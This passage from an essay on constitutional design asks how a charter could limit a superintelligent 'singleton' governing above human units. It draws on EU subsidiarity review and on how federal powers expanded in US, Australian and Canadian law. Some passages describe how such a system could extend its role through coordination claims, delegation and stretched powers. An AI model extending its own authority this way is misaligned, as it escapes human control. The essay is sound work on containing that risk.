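Rost uses subsidiarity as one of six criteria for judging a superintelligent system with a limited role at the top of an otherwise human order. Subsidiarity requires that lower levels be unable to cope with a problem before a higher level takes it on. Because the system would outperform every lower institution at almost any task of government, this requirement is "trivially satisfied" for an ever wider range of problems.

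For the comparative half of the EU test, Rost's conclusion follows immediately. Suppose a national health service saves 90 of every 100 patients with some disease. A centre passes the comparison as soon as it can save 91. Under the standard in the second step, a country that only has to save 85 keeps the task however good the centre becomes, as long as the standard stays at 85. But people would probably raise it once the centre had shown that it could save 99. Nine deaths per hundred patients would then look avoidable, and few voters would still call the national service sufficient.

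Voters might then hand over the service themselves. Rost expects lower legislatures to delegate more and more powers to a centre that performs well, each time by a proper democratic decision, until they have few left. A right that only the unit can give up does not prevent this. A charter could slow the process by making delegations expire unless the unit renews them, though a unit that has closed its own health service may have no real choice but to renew.

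Pius's argument about scarce attention gives even the most capable central authority some reason, on grounds of efficiency, to leave tasks to others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him, because an hour spent typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Economists call this comparative advantage. The argument weakens as the centre's capacity becomes cheaper. A machine that can run another copy of itself for each new task gives up much less by taking one on, although the computers and electricity it needs still have other uses.

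His idea that the larger body should help the smaller ones suggests a change of wording, in which a charter could treat the units as unable to do something only if they would fail *even with the centre's help*. A centre that knew how to save 99 patients would then have to share the treatment instead of taking over the hospitals. The units would still make the decisions, though they might come to depend on advice they could not check.

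A charter could adopt a stricter clause that sends a task to the top only where one unit's conduct defeats another's efforts. The centre's ability to do the task better would not count as a reason. However good a country's hospitals are, it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from releasing an engineered virus, because it has no authority over the laboratory. This would be true even if the centre were no more capable than the units. If a country's schools merely teach mathematics less well than the centre could, the task would stay with the country. This rule is close to Oates's case of spillovers, and it is one way to read the treaty's phrase about "scale or effects".

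Even this clause leaves the centre room to expand, because almost any policy has some effect across a border. Badly taught pupils, for example, may later move to another unit. Rost points out that a system good at finding connections between fields has an incentive to extend its role in the name of coordination. A charter would therefore need to specify how large a spillover must be before the centre may act, and somebody other than the centre would have to measure it. Rost considers this problem of institutional design hard but solvable, and suggests boundaries that an independent reviewer can enforce.

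### How the EU enforces the test

The EU has tried two kinds of outside review, one by national parliaments and one by judges. EUR-Lex's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016) sets out both. The Commission must send its draft laws to the national parliaments at the same time as to the EU's own legislators, with a detailed statement of why the Union should act. Each national parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two. Parliaments have eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why a draft breaches subsidiarity.

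If the objections reach a third of the votes, currently 18 out of 54, the institution behind the draft must review it, which officials call a yellow card. The threshold is a quarter for drafts on police cooperation and criminal justice. After the review, the institution may maintain, amend or withdraw the draft, but it must give reasons. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, objections that reach a simple majority of the votes produce an orange card. If the Commission still maintains its proposal, 55 per cent of the governments in the Council or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can reject it for breach of subsidiarity.

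National parliaments have shown three yellow cards and no orange ones. The first came in May 2012, against Monti II, a draft regulation on the relation between the right to strike and companies' freedom to do business across borders. Twelve chambers objected. A news report from the time, *More than one in three national Parliaments rejects the European Commission’s proposal*, put their votes at 19, just over the threshold of 18. The Commission withdrew the draft, citing lack of support in the Council, but denied that it had breached subsidiarity. The draft needed the agreement of every government in the Council, so it might well have failed anyway.

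In October 2013, 14 chambers from 11 countries issued the second card, against a proposed European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission maintained its proposal, and 20 countries eventually went ahead without the others, according to a resolution of the European Parliament (2025). In May 2016, 14 chambers from 11 countries objected to new rules for workers whom employers send temporarily to another member country. The Commission again maintained its proposal, arguing that sending workers abroad is by definition a cross-border matter, and the rules became law in 2018.

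National parliaments had not issued a fourth yellow card by the end of 2025. According to Portfolio's account of the Commission's report for that year, parliaments submitted 258 opinions on drafts to which subsidiarity applied. About 7 per cent alleged a breach, and no draft drew more than two such objections. When the Commission proposed phasing out Russian gas, only the Hungarian and Slovak parliaments objected. Each has a single chamber and therefore two votes, so together they had four of the 18 votes needed for a card.

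This silence may be partly because most drafts comply. But many parliaments use the procedure to complain about a law's content, a purpose it was not designed for. The legal scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat, whom Rost cites, found that the opinions on Monti II were mostly complaints of this kind. The European Parliament considers the procedure too cumbersome and wants to extend the eight weeks to twelve. In 2024, a conference of national parliamentary committees asked for a lower threshold, but the Commission refused, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

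The Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity, according to a 2021 working paper quoted in the European Parliament's history. The Court gives the EU's legislators wide discretion. It asks whether they were *entitled to consider*, on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union could better achieve the objective, rather than deciding that question itself.

In the Philip Morris judgment of 2016, the Court upheld an EU ban on flavoured cigarettes. The law aimed both to protect health and to keep a single market in tobacco products. The Court reasoned that even if countries could protect health better by themselves, their different rules would divide the market, so the Union could better achieve the two objectives together. This is very close to the problem Davies identified. Once a law also aims at a common market, a country cannot keep its own rule just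 because that rule protects health well.

National parliaments have rarely used the courts. The European Parliament's 2025 resolution lists two cases that arose from their review procedure, and the Court found no breach in either. A national parliament first brought its own action in August 2024, when 60 of the 577 members of the French National Assembly used a right under the French constitution to challenge an EU law on asylum and migration.

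The EU's limited restraint probably owes more to the Council, where national governments vote on most laws before they pass. A government that wants to keep a task can vote against losing it, bargain for an exception or gather enough allies to block the law, without having to prove that the law violates subsidiarity. The units under a singleton would need a similar vote written into the charter, and the centre would have to depend on the result.

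## Writing the list of top-level powers

After choosing the centre's tasks, a drafter has to put them into words that other people will apply long afterwards. The American framers wrote their list with particular failures in mind. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2009) describes a Congress that had no reliable income and could not pay off its war debts or make the states honour the peace treaty with Britain. Each state gained by leaving the cost of common tasks to the others. Congress could already borrow. The new list added a power to tax, which gave it income to repay its loans, and a power to regulate trade with foreign countries and between the states.

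A list also needs rules for matters it omits and matters that fall under two of its headings. Existing charters differ a good deal on both.

### Four existing lists

Most of the American list is in Article I, section 8 of the constitution, which has 18 clauses on matters such as taxes, coinage, post offices and war. The last clause lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's powers. The constitution does not list the states' powers. Instead, the Tenth Amendment, added in 1791, reserves to the states or the people every power that the constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The states can usually legislate on the matters on Congress's list too, as they do on income tax, but a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Only a few matters, such as coining money, are closed to the states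 altogether.

The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), a proposal by academics and former officials, copies the Tenth Amendment's formula almost word for word. The new clause would replace the present UN Charter's ban on intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The drafters acknowledge that it is less categorical. What member states keep depends on how the centre's powers are interpreted, and broad grants of power could leave them little or nothing. The drafters add a subsidiarity clause, but it allows global legislation wherever states are "unable or unwilling to achieve similarly effective solutions", and a centre that does everything better would almost always meet that test.

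Canada's constitution of 1867 has two main lists of powers. Section 92 gives the provinces 16 classes of subject, including hospitals, town government and "property and civil rights in the province". Section 91 lets the federal parliament make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada on anything outside the provincial list, and adds 29 headings as examples. Aircraft did not exist in 1867, and in 1952 the Supreme Court of Canada held that they came under the federal remainder. This remainder is smaller than the wording suggests, because "property and civil rights" covers most contracts and a great deal of private business. A default rule therefore gives one level less power when the other level's list is worded more broadly.

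Both Canadian lists are exclusive, so each matter belongs to only one level of government, but a single activity often involves matters from both lists. Parliament can make drunk driving a crime, and a province can suspend the driver's licence because it licenses drivers. Judges ask what each law is mainly about, and if both laws are valid but conflict, the federal one prevails. For old-age pensions, the constitution lets provincial law prevail instead. A constitution can therefore let the centre and the units share a subject without giving the centre's law priority in every conflict.

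India's constitution of 1950 leaves fewer gaps. It began with 97 entries for the national parliament, 66 for the states and 47 for both. The entries are detailed enough to put lighthouses on the national list and burial grounds on the state one. Anything unlisted goes to the national parliament. Where entries overlap, the national list prevails over the other two. On the shared list, national law prevails over state law unless the state law has the President's assent. Since the President acts on the advice of the national cabinet, a state can depart from national law only with the cabinet's permission, and Parliament can still override it later. Constitutional amendments can also move entries between lists, as one did in 1976 when it transferred education and forests from the state list to the shared one.

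The European Union starts from the principle of conferral, under which it has only the competences that the member countries have given it in the treaties. Articles 2 to 6 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sort those competences by how much room they leave to the members:

- *Exclusive* competences are the customs union, the competition rules that the internal market needs, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of fish stocks and trade policy. Members may make law on these only with the Union's permission or to carry out its acts.
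- *Shared* competences include the internal market, the environment, transport and energy. Members may legislate as far as the Union has not done so, and they regain the room if it repeals its law. In research, space and development aid, Union action does not displace theirs at all.
- *Supporting* competences include health, education, culture and tourism. The Union may fund and coordinate what members do, but it may not harmonise their laws.

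The Union also coordinates its members' economic and employment policies under a separate article. Any power that the treaties do not give the Union stays with the member countries. If the treaties give the Union a power without classifying it, the Union shares that power with the member countries.

When a draft law fits two headings, the Union normally has to use the one that matches the law's main aim. The heading determines the voting rule and whether the Union may harmonise national rules at all. For example, the Union could not have harmonised national rules under the health heading, but it banned flavoured cigarettes under its power over the internal market. An exclusion written into one heading may do little if another heading covers the same conduct, so a drafter who wants an exclusion to hold has to apply it to the whole charter.

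### Subject, purpose and instrument

These differences reflect a choice about how to define a power. A drafter can define it by subject, such as currency or fisheries, or by purpose, as the EU treaty does when it lets the Union harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. A drafter can also define it by instrument, meaning an action the centre may take, such as inspecting, taxing or prohibiting.

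Subjects have blurred edges, but most matters fall clearly outside any given one. Anyone can see that a law on school meals is not a law on currency. However, a list of subjects can become outdated. The American constitution lets Congress raise armies and maintain a navy, but does not mention an air force. Americans have had no trouble interpreting it to allow one, but a world charter that listed the weapons of its own day could fail to cover a more important weapon invented later.

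Drafters like to define a power by its purpose because a purpose covers things that nobody foresaw. But deciding whether a law serves a purpose means predicting its effects, which have no natural stopping point. School meals affect children's health, which later affects how much they can work, which affects what their country sells abroad. Each step may be true, and the connection with the internal market gets weaker but never clearly ends. The Union has used its internal market power for rules on toys, cigarettes and phone chargers.

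As with spillovers, the better a centre is at tracing effects, the more it may regulate, so its power needs another limit, such as a minimum size of effect or a list of excluded subjects. The EU treaty excludes taxes, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees from its general internal market power.

A list of instruments limits what the centre can do to people. A centre that may only inspect, for example, cannot prohibit anything. But the centre can use an instrument on almost any subject. Congress has no listed power over guns as such, but in 1934 it used its power to tax to put a $200 tax on each transfer of a machine gun, roughly the price of the gun, in order to keep such guns out of circulation.

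The Global Governance Forum has tried to use procedure to limit a power with a very broad purpose. Its proposed Article 15 would let the General Assembly and a new Parliamentary Assembly pass binding resolutions against an urgent threat to "human species survival in whole or in part". These resolutions would override treaties and could apply directly to companies and individuals. Four-fifths of each assembly would have to approve a resolution, so 39 of the 193 member states could block it if all of them voted. Resolutions would have to respect human rights and restrict states no more than strictly necessary, and they could not deal with wars or threats to the peace. The International Court of Justice would make the final ruling on their legality.

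None of this determines which other subjects a resolution may cover. If the assemblies found that a farming method endangered part of humanity, they could regulate farming. The main protection is the vote, which is useful as long as the centre needs it.

### Two lists for a world government

The choice of wording divided the world federalists, a movement that grew up around the Second World War and wanted a world government with limited powers. Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer, and Louis Sohn, an international lawyer at Harvard, wrote *World Peace through World Law* (1958) as a set of amendments to the UN Charter. The historian Joseph Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, describes how the amendments would have abolished all national military forces in steps over ten years and given the UN its own peace force. Countries would have kept only lightly armed police. World courts could have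 tried individuals, including heads of government, for breaking the laws against war. The plan left other matters to the nations but made the Charter easier to amend so that the UN's powers could grow.

A committee at the University of Chicago had already published a much longer list. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) gave its Federal Republic of the World 19 headings of power. The republic would command federal armed forces and limit the weapons and militias of the member states. It would also levy taxes, issue money, control credit, approve laws on migration and make the final decision on changes to state boundaries. It could regulate any commerce "affected with federal interest", a phrase the grant does not define. One heading covers the "progressive fulfillment" of human duties and rights.

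The draft leaves all other powers to the states or nations, another borrowing from the Tenth Amendment, but it is hard to name many that they would safely keep. It also declares earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race, and subordinates every owner's use of them to the common good.

Baratta's history, *The Politics of World Federation*, sets out the quarrel between the two camps. Clark, a *minimalist*, argued that nations would accept only the powers needed to keep the peace, and could add others by amendment once the federation had proved trustworthy. Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, the professor of literature who led the Chicago work, was a *maximalist*. He thought that a government concerned only with security would be a world police state, and that a world government had to be able to do justice from the start because injustice was the root of the crisis.

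Borgese was right that a centre that can only suppress violence will put down a rising against an unjust government and leave the injustice in place. But that doesn't mean the centre needs to control credit and migration. A short list of rights that every unit must respect would meet part of his objection while giving the centre far less power.

Clark's case was mostly about what nations would accept in his own time. There is a better reason to give a singleton few powers at first. The units can add a power later if they find they need it, but they may be unable to take one back from a centre they can't resist.

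Keeping the list of powers minimal proved hard, even on paper. Clark and Sohn included a World Equity Tribunal to recommend settlements of political disputes, and its recommendations would become binding if four-fifths of the General Assembly agreed. They also added a World Development Authority to help poorer countries, because they thought extreme inequality endangered peace. These may well be good ideas, but they also show how the list grows when drafters who want to prevent war think seriously about its causes.

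In 1949, 111 members of the US House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy, sponsored a resolution calling for a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace". If preserving peace turned out to require control of trade or schooling, adequate powers would no longer be very limited.

According to *The Politics of World Federation*, the movement never openly settled the dispute, but nearly all federalists are now maximalists. That is evidence about opinion in a small movement. No government has operated under either list, so nobody knows how well the limits in either would hold.

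### A power to prevent war, worded three ways

Suppose that a drafter wants the centre to prevent war between units and to do as little else as possible. The power could take any of these forms:

1. By subject: the centre may make laws on armed forces and weapons of war.
2. By purpose: the centre may take any measure that helps to prevent war between units.
3. By instrument: the centre may inspect any site, order the destruction of any weapon and station troops on the border between two units.

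Border tariffs fall outside the subject wording, except for something like a duty on imported tanks. Under the instrument wording, inspectors could visit the customs house but could not change the rates. The purpose wording covers tariffs, and the centre could use it in good faith. Cordell Hull, US Secretary of State from 1933 to 1944, argued for years that high tariffs and trade barriers led to war.

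The purpose wording also covers school textbooks. UNESCO's 1945 constitution says that "wars begin in the minds of men", and the League of Nations had already set up a voluntary procedure for countries to ask one another to correct hostile passages in schoolbooks. A centre with a power to take any measure against war could order those corrections, and then perhaps write the books. If it instead had a power over armed forces, it could regulate the manuals at military colleges, and with a power of inspection it could read every textbook in the world but not change any of them.

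Police weapons are harder, because a unit can hide an army inside its police. East Germany did this from 1952 with a "barracked people's police" that had tanks and became the national army four years later. The purpose wording clearly covers such a force. The subject wording probably covers its tanks and machine guns but probably not its pistols, so there would be disputes, but only about a fairly narrow range of equipment. The instrument wording is the most drastic. It lets the centre destroy every police pistol in a peaceful unit, because it doesn't limit the purpose of the destruction.

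A drafter can do better by requiring all three conditions at once. The clause might read: "To prevent war between units, the centre may inspect, limit and destroy weapons of war, meaning any weapon heavier than a rifle, whoever holds it." The centre could not then regulate tariffs or textbooks, and it could take tanks from the police but not pistols. If the charter instead listed the conditions as separate powers, as the Chicago draft does with its headings, each would add to the centre's power rather than limit the others.

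Under this wording, if a tariff quarrel or a campaign of hatred brings two units close to war, the centre can act only on their weapons. It may also be powerless against a weapon that does not fit the definition, such as a virus engineered with ordinary laboratory equipment. In most federations, a gap like that causes delay while the members argue about an amendment, but under a world authority it could lead to everyone's death.

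One way to narrow the gap is to let the units expand the definition of a weapon by vote, with a threshold as high as the four-fifths that the Global Governance Forum proposes. The purpose and the permitted instruments would stay fixed. The centre could ask for a new entry on the list but could not add one itself.

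## How courts and legislatures stretch a limited list

A central government that cannot add to its list of powers can still gain power if legislators find new uses for the powers already listed and judges accept those uses. Most long-lived federations have become more centralised, often without anyone breaking a rule. The same few methods appear under quite different constitutions, so a drafter can prepare for at least some of them.

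### Implied means

In 1816 Congress chartered a second national bank, although the constitution did not mention one. Maryland taxed the bank, and James McCulloch, the cashier of its Baltimore branch, refused to pay. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court upheld the charter. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that Congress may pursue any legitimate end within the scope of the constitution by any appropriate means that the constitution does not forbid. The bank qualified because it helped the government to collect taxes, borrow money and pay its armies.

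Much of the argument concerned the clause about "necessary and proper" laws. Marshall took "necessary" to mean useful or appropriate rather than indispensable. He also noted that the Articles of Confederation had left the states every power not "expressly" given to Congress, whereas the Tenth Amendment omits "expressly". A drafter who wants a stricter list could restore that word, but it did not stop the Congress of the Confederation from chartering a bank in 1781 with no express power to do so.

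Madison had signed the 1816 charter as president. But according to Teaching American History's *McCulloch v. Maryland*, he thought Marshall's reasoning made it impossible to set any "practical limit" to the powers of Congress. In a letter of 1819, he explained that all parts of an economy are connected, so a clever legislature can present almost any measure as a means to some permitted end.

Marshall's ruling allowed a bank but did not require one, so President Andrew Jackson could still veto a bill to renew the bank's charter in 1832. He thought the bank was unconstitutional even though the Court had upheld it. A world authority's charter could similarly let any one of several bodies block a measure that it considers beyond the centre's powers.

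### Adding up small effects

Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small farm in Ohio. Under a federal law that limited the supply of wheat to raise its price, officials allotted him 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop, but he sowed 23. The extra 11.9 acres yielded 239 bushels, and at 49 cents a bushel he owed a penalty of $117.11. Filburn usually sold some of his wheat, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour for the household and kept the rest for seed. The quota covered all of it, including wheat that never left the farm.

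Filburn argued that growing wheat for one's own use was not interstate commerce, so Congress could not regulate it. The US Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) rejected this in roughly four steps:

1. A farmer who uses his own wheat does not buy any, so home-grown wheat competes with wheat on the market.
2. One farmer's consumption makes no difference to the price, but the consumption of all such farmers together does. The amount of wheat used on the farms that grew it varied by more than 20 per cent of average production.
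3. Congress may regulate the price of wheat in interstate trade, and therefore also any activity that substantially affects it.
4. Congress may therefore regulate each farmer, however trivial his own contribution.

Earlier decisions had treated farming, mining and manufacturing as local matters whose effects on commerce were only "indirect". Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion, thought these labels were useless once the Court looked at actual economic effects.

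The second step is the dangerous one for a drafter, because nearly any common activity will reach a charter's minimum cross-border effect if the centre may add up the effects of everyone who does it. The charter would also have to specify whose effect counts. Applying the minimum to each farm separately would have protected Filburn, but it would also protect each of a million chimneys that together poison a neighbouring unit's air. A reasonable compromise is to let the centre add up effects only for a few listed harms, such as pollution.

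In 1995, in *United States v. Lopez*, the Supreme Court finally ruled that an activity was too remote from commerce for Congress to regulate. Alfonso Lopez, a student in Texas, had broken a federal law against guns near schools by taking a handgun to school. The government argued that such guns lead to violence, which raises insurance costs and disrupts lessons, and that badly taught children become less productive workers. By five votes to four, the Court held that carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity. The majority also objected that the government's reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything people do.

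*Lopez* was the first decision in nearly sixty years to strike down a federal law for exceeding the commerce power. Congress passed the law again the following year, limited to guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, which covers almost every gun. In 2005 the Court relied on Filburn's case to let Congress ban home-grown cannabis, even for patients whom California allowed to use it. *Lopez* does limit Congress, but Congress can draft around it fairly easily, and it does little for people whose activity is economic.

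### Conditional money

A centre that cannot order the units to do something may be able to pay them to do it. In 1984 the US Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold some highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the law. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could do this even if it had no power to set a drinking age directly.

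The Court set limits on such conditions. They must serve the general welfare, be clear enough that a state knows what it is accepting, relate to a national concern (here, safe travel between states) and not induce a state to violate the constitution. The pressure must also stop short of compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose 5 per cent of its money under certain highway programmes, which the Court considered mild encouragement. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

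In her dissent, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed a narrower rule. She accepted that Congress may require the highways it pays for to be safe, but she did not think it could use highway money to change a state's rules in other areas only tangentially connected with the road. A charter could adopt her rule by allowing conditions only on how a unit spends the grant.

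The strongest example of financial pressure comes from Australia, where both levels of government taxed incomes until 1942. That year the national parliament raised its rates high enough to collect what both levels had collected. It offered each state a grant to replace the lost revenue, on condition that the state levied no income tax. Other laws required people to pay federal tax before state tax and allowed the federal government to take over the states' tax offices. Four states challenged the laws in court and lost.

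Suppose people in one state used to pay 12 to the national government and 8 to the state. They now pay 20 to the national government, which grants 8 to the state. If the state brings back its own tax of 8, it loses the grant and has no more money than before, while its people pay 28. No Australian state has levied an income tax since, although every state still has the legal power to do so.

Chief Justice John Latham acknowledged that the same method could make the states almost completely dependent on the national government, but he thought that was for voters to prevent. Only the seizure of the tax offices depended on the wartime defence power, and the High Court upheld the conditional grants again in 1957. O'Connor's rule on conditions would help the states here, but not enough, because a centre that can tax without limit can leave the units very little to tax.

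In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court found that Congress had used funding to compel the states. Congress had told them to extend Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. Seven of the nine justices thought this left the states no real choice, and the Court allowed Congress to withhold only the new money. In 2025 ten states still had not joined the expansion. It is unclear how much pressure is permissible between a small part of a highway grant and a tenth of a state's budget.

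The same judgment shows that limiting one power can have little effect when another power supports the same law. Five justices agreed that Congress could not use its commerce power to make people buy health insurance, but a different majority of five upheld the requirement by treating the penalty for having no insurance as a tax.

### Treaties

Australia's constitution gives the national parliament power over "external affairs" but none over the environment as such. In 1982 Tasmania began work on a hydroelectric dam that would have flooded a wild river valley. Australia had nominated the area for protection under the world heritage treaty, and in 1983 the national parliament banned the dam to carry out the treaty. The High Court upheld the main part of the ban four to three. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs, who dissented, warned that because a treaty can deal with any subject, a national government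 that can enforce every treaty it signs can make law on any subject.

By contrast, Canada's highest court in 1937, the Privy Council in London, struck down federal laws on wages and working hours that were meant to fulfil labour treaties. It ruled that the federal government could sign such treaties, but only the provinces could pass the laws needed to carry them out.

A singleton would have few or no foreign countries to make treaties with, so it could rarely use treaties to extend its powers. But it could extend them in a similar way if its charter let it enforce agreements among its units. Two units could then give it power over schools everywhere by signing an agreement on curricula. The charter should therefore limit the effect of such an agreement to the units that sign it.

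### Purposes and objectives in the European Union

The EU's internal market power is now in Article 114 of its main working treaty. In 1998 the Union used an earlier version of this article to ban nearly all tobacco advertising. Germany, which had voted against the ban, sued, and the Court of Justice annulled the ban in 2000 in the *Tobacco Advertising* case. The judges held that the article gives the Union no general power to regulate the market. A law must actually help to remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and banning advertisements on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays did neither.

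The Union adopted a narrower ban in 2003 that covered the press, radio, the internet and the sponsorship of cross-border events, and Germany lost its second challenge. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has called the Court's case law a "drafting guide" because legislators have learned to recite the obstacles and distortions the judges look for.

Article 352 applies where the treaties set an objective but provide no power to reach it. The member governments may then supply the power by unanimous vote, with the European Parliament's consent. In the 1970s, governments used an earlier version to set up a regional development fund and to protect wild birds, years before the treaties gave them any power over the environment. The article lets the EU's powers grow with every government's consent but without the national ratification that a treaty amendment needs. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional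 Court partly made up for the missing ratification by ruling that the German government may not vote for such a measure until the German parliament has approved it by law.

Judges also inferred a power to make treaties from the power to make internal rules. In 1970 the member countries were negotiating a wider European agreement, known as ERTA, on lorry drivers' working hours. The treaty gave the Community, as the Union then was, no express power to make transport agreements with non-member countries. But the Community had adopted its own rules on drivers' hours in 1969, and the Commission argued that the right to negotiate had passed to the Community. In 1971 the Court agreed in principle that once the Community has common rules, its members may not make outside agreements that would affect those rules. The Commission still lost the case, because the negotiations had started long before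 the rules existed. The governments therefore had little reason to defy the ruling, though it limited them a good deal later, since every new internal law could now take away some of their freedom to make treaties.

After the successful challenges in *Lopez* and *Tobacco Advertising*, legislators knew what their laws had lacked and added it to the next version. The Medicaid ruling has had a more lasting effect because it gave the states a choice that Congress cannot remove by redrafting. In 2021 Congress could only offer more money to the states that had not yet expanded Medicaid. A drafter should probably prefer remedies that leave a unit free to refuse over remedies that only require the centre to redraft its law.

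### Measuring centralisation in six federations

Famous cases are a biased sample, because lawyers remember the ones that changed something. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the whole process in six countries, from the founding of each federation to 2010. For each decade, they gave each of 22 policy fields one score for who makes the law and another for who administers it. They also scored five fiscal categories, such as the share of its revenue that a unit raises itself. Their scale runs from 1, where the centre has exclusive control, through 4, where the two levels share control equally, to 7, where the units have exclusive control. The 49 scores at each of 79 points in time across the six countries give 3,871 observations.

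All changes in law-making power in Australia and Switzerland were towards the centre, as were 89 per cent of those in the United States. Centralisation was much smaller in Germany and India, which started out more centralised. In Canada, centralising and decentralising changes in policy were equally frequent, but the net result was slight decentralisation. Canada was the most centralised of the four older federations at its founding but the least centralised of all six by 2010.

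| Federation | Units today | Holder of unlisted powers | Referendum needed to amend | Net change in law-making power | Main instruments of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6 | Units | Yes | Large, to the centre | Grants, court rulings |
| Canada | 10 | Centre | No | Slight, to the units | Court rulings, ordinary laws |
| Germany | 16 | Units | No | Small, to the centre | Amendments, ordinary laws |
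| India | 28 | Centre | No | Small, to the centre | Amendments, court rulings |
| Switzerland | 26 | Units | Yes | Large, to the centre | Amendments, framework laws |
| United States | 50 | Units | No | Large, to the centre | Court rulings, framework laws |

More than three-quarters of the shifts in law-making power were small, at a single point, and many happened without a war or an economic crisis. The shifts were largest in social welfare, environmental protection and agriculture. The units generally kept more control over their money than over their laws, and in Switzerland and the United States they increasingly administered policies that the centre had made. A charter that protects only the units' revenue could therefore leave them well funded but mainly carrying out the centre's policies.

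Several protections that constitutional designers recommend did not predict which federations resisted centralisation. Australia, Switzerland and the United States leave unlisted powers to their states or cantons, yet all three centralised heavily. Canada, which leaves unlisted powers to the federal parliament, did not centralise heavily. Referendums occasionally blocked a transfer of power in Australia and Switzerland but did not stop the trend. Having few provinces may have helped Canada, since a small group should find it easier to act together, but having few states did not help Australia.

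Dardanelli and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the influence of judges, especially in Australia, Canada and the United States. The Canadian shift was largest in employment relations, where the Privy Council had struck down a federal law on labour disputes in 1925. They also found that centralisation went further where people came to identify mainly with the whole country. In Canada, many people identify strongly with their province, and Quebec regards itself as a nation. Switzerland, like Canada, has more than one language, but its people share a national identity, and it centralised.

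### What six cases can show

The evidence is thinner than the number of observations suggests. Canada's score for a field in 1950 is mostly its score for 1940, so the thousands of entries describe only six countries' histories. Dardanelli and colleagues considered far more possible causes than countries, and they describe their assessment of causes as qualitative. The finding on identity depends heavily on Canada, the only one of the six that they class as multinational. All six countries have also survived. We might learn more about units that leave before the centre absorbs them from a sample that included Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union.

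Three counterexamples among the six cases are enough to refute the claim that reserving unlisted powers to the units will keep a federation decentralised. They do not show that the clause is useless, since the units that won it at the founding also had the most power to lose. But by 2010 law-making in all the federations except Canada averaged around 3 on the scale, whoever held the unlisted powers. If the clause were a strong protection, the federations that had it ought to have ended up at least somewhat more decentralised than the others.

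The original dataset stops in 2010. *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan, with yearly scores up to 2020. All five had moved between democracy and authoritarian rule. Law-making became more centralised in each over the federation's whole history, by an average of 2.38 points in Argentina but only 0.36 in Pakistan. Authoritarian governments often abolished the units' elected institutions, but some gave the units more control over policy.

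The threat that Quebec might secede seems to have restrained Canada's federal government, whereas the wars over Biafra and Bangladesh helped to centralise Nigeria and Pakistan. Strong local identity may protect a unit only where the central government responds by bargaining, and a government that is certain to win a war has less reason to bargain.

Another measure seems to point the opposite way. The Regional Authority Index scores the powers of regional governments from 1950 onwards, and the OECD reports that these powers grew in 67 per cent of countries between 1970 and 2018 and shrank in only 10 per cent. Many of these countries, such as France and Italy, were unitary states that created regional governments or strengthened weak ones, so they had little regional power to lose. Dardanelli, in *De/Centralisation in Federations*, adds that the index misses important shifts in policy and money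 within federations. He is comparing it with his own dataset, but the objection is plausible. The index gives a lot of weight to elected regional institutions, and an American state keeps its legislature and governor when Congress takes over its environmental policy.

The two measures also partly agree. All five federations in the 2023 extension became less centralised in policy between 1970 and 2020. The University of Bergen's *Updating the Regional Authority Index (RAI) for the European Commission* describes plans to update the index during 2026 so that it covers 45 countries up to 2025. The evidence so far fits a long drift towards the centre in most federations, partly reversed in some over the last half-century, but it does not show that every federation must centralise.

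### Whether voters wanted it

The units may have lost power because their own people wanted them to, and there is good evidence for this. Switzerland centralised mainly through constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Eighty-one per cent of the American wheat growers who voted on the quota that Filburn exceeded supported it. Dardanelli and colleagues also found that public attitudes shaped the changes, and they cite research showing that judges rarely stray far from public opinion.

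The reply works less well for Australia. Its voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposed constitutional amendments. In 1944 they refused to give the national parliament 14 extra powers for the years after the war, including control over employment and health. The national government gained much of its added power through court rulings and grants.

Which voters one counts also matters. In March 1983 Australians elected a government that had promised to stop the Tasmanian dam, but Tasmania gave all five of its lower-house seats to the party that opposed federal intervention. A national majority overrode a local one, which a limited list is supposed to prevent on matters that belong to the units.

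If most people in every unit want the centre to take something over, the result is hard to call a failure of the charter, but they may later change their minds. Law-making in Germany and India moved very slightly back towards the units after 1980, under central governments that had to win elections. Voters under a singleton could recover a power in the same way only if the centre still had to give them what they voted for.

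## Writing emergency powers that end

An emergency can move much power to the centre in a day, because most charters let the centre act in a crisis without the usual votes and limits. Court rulings and conditional grants usually take decades to move power there.

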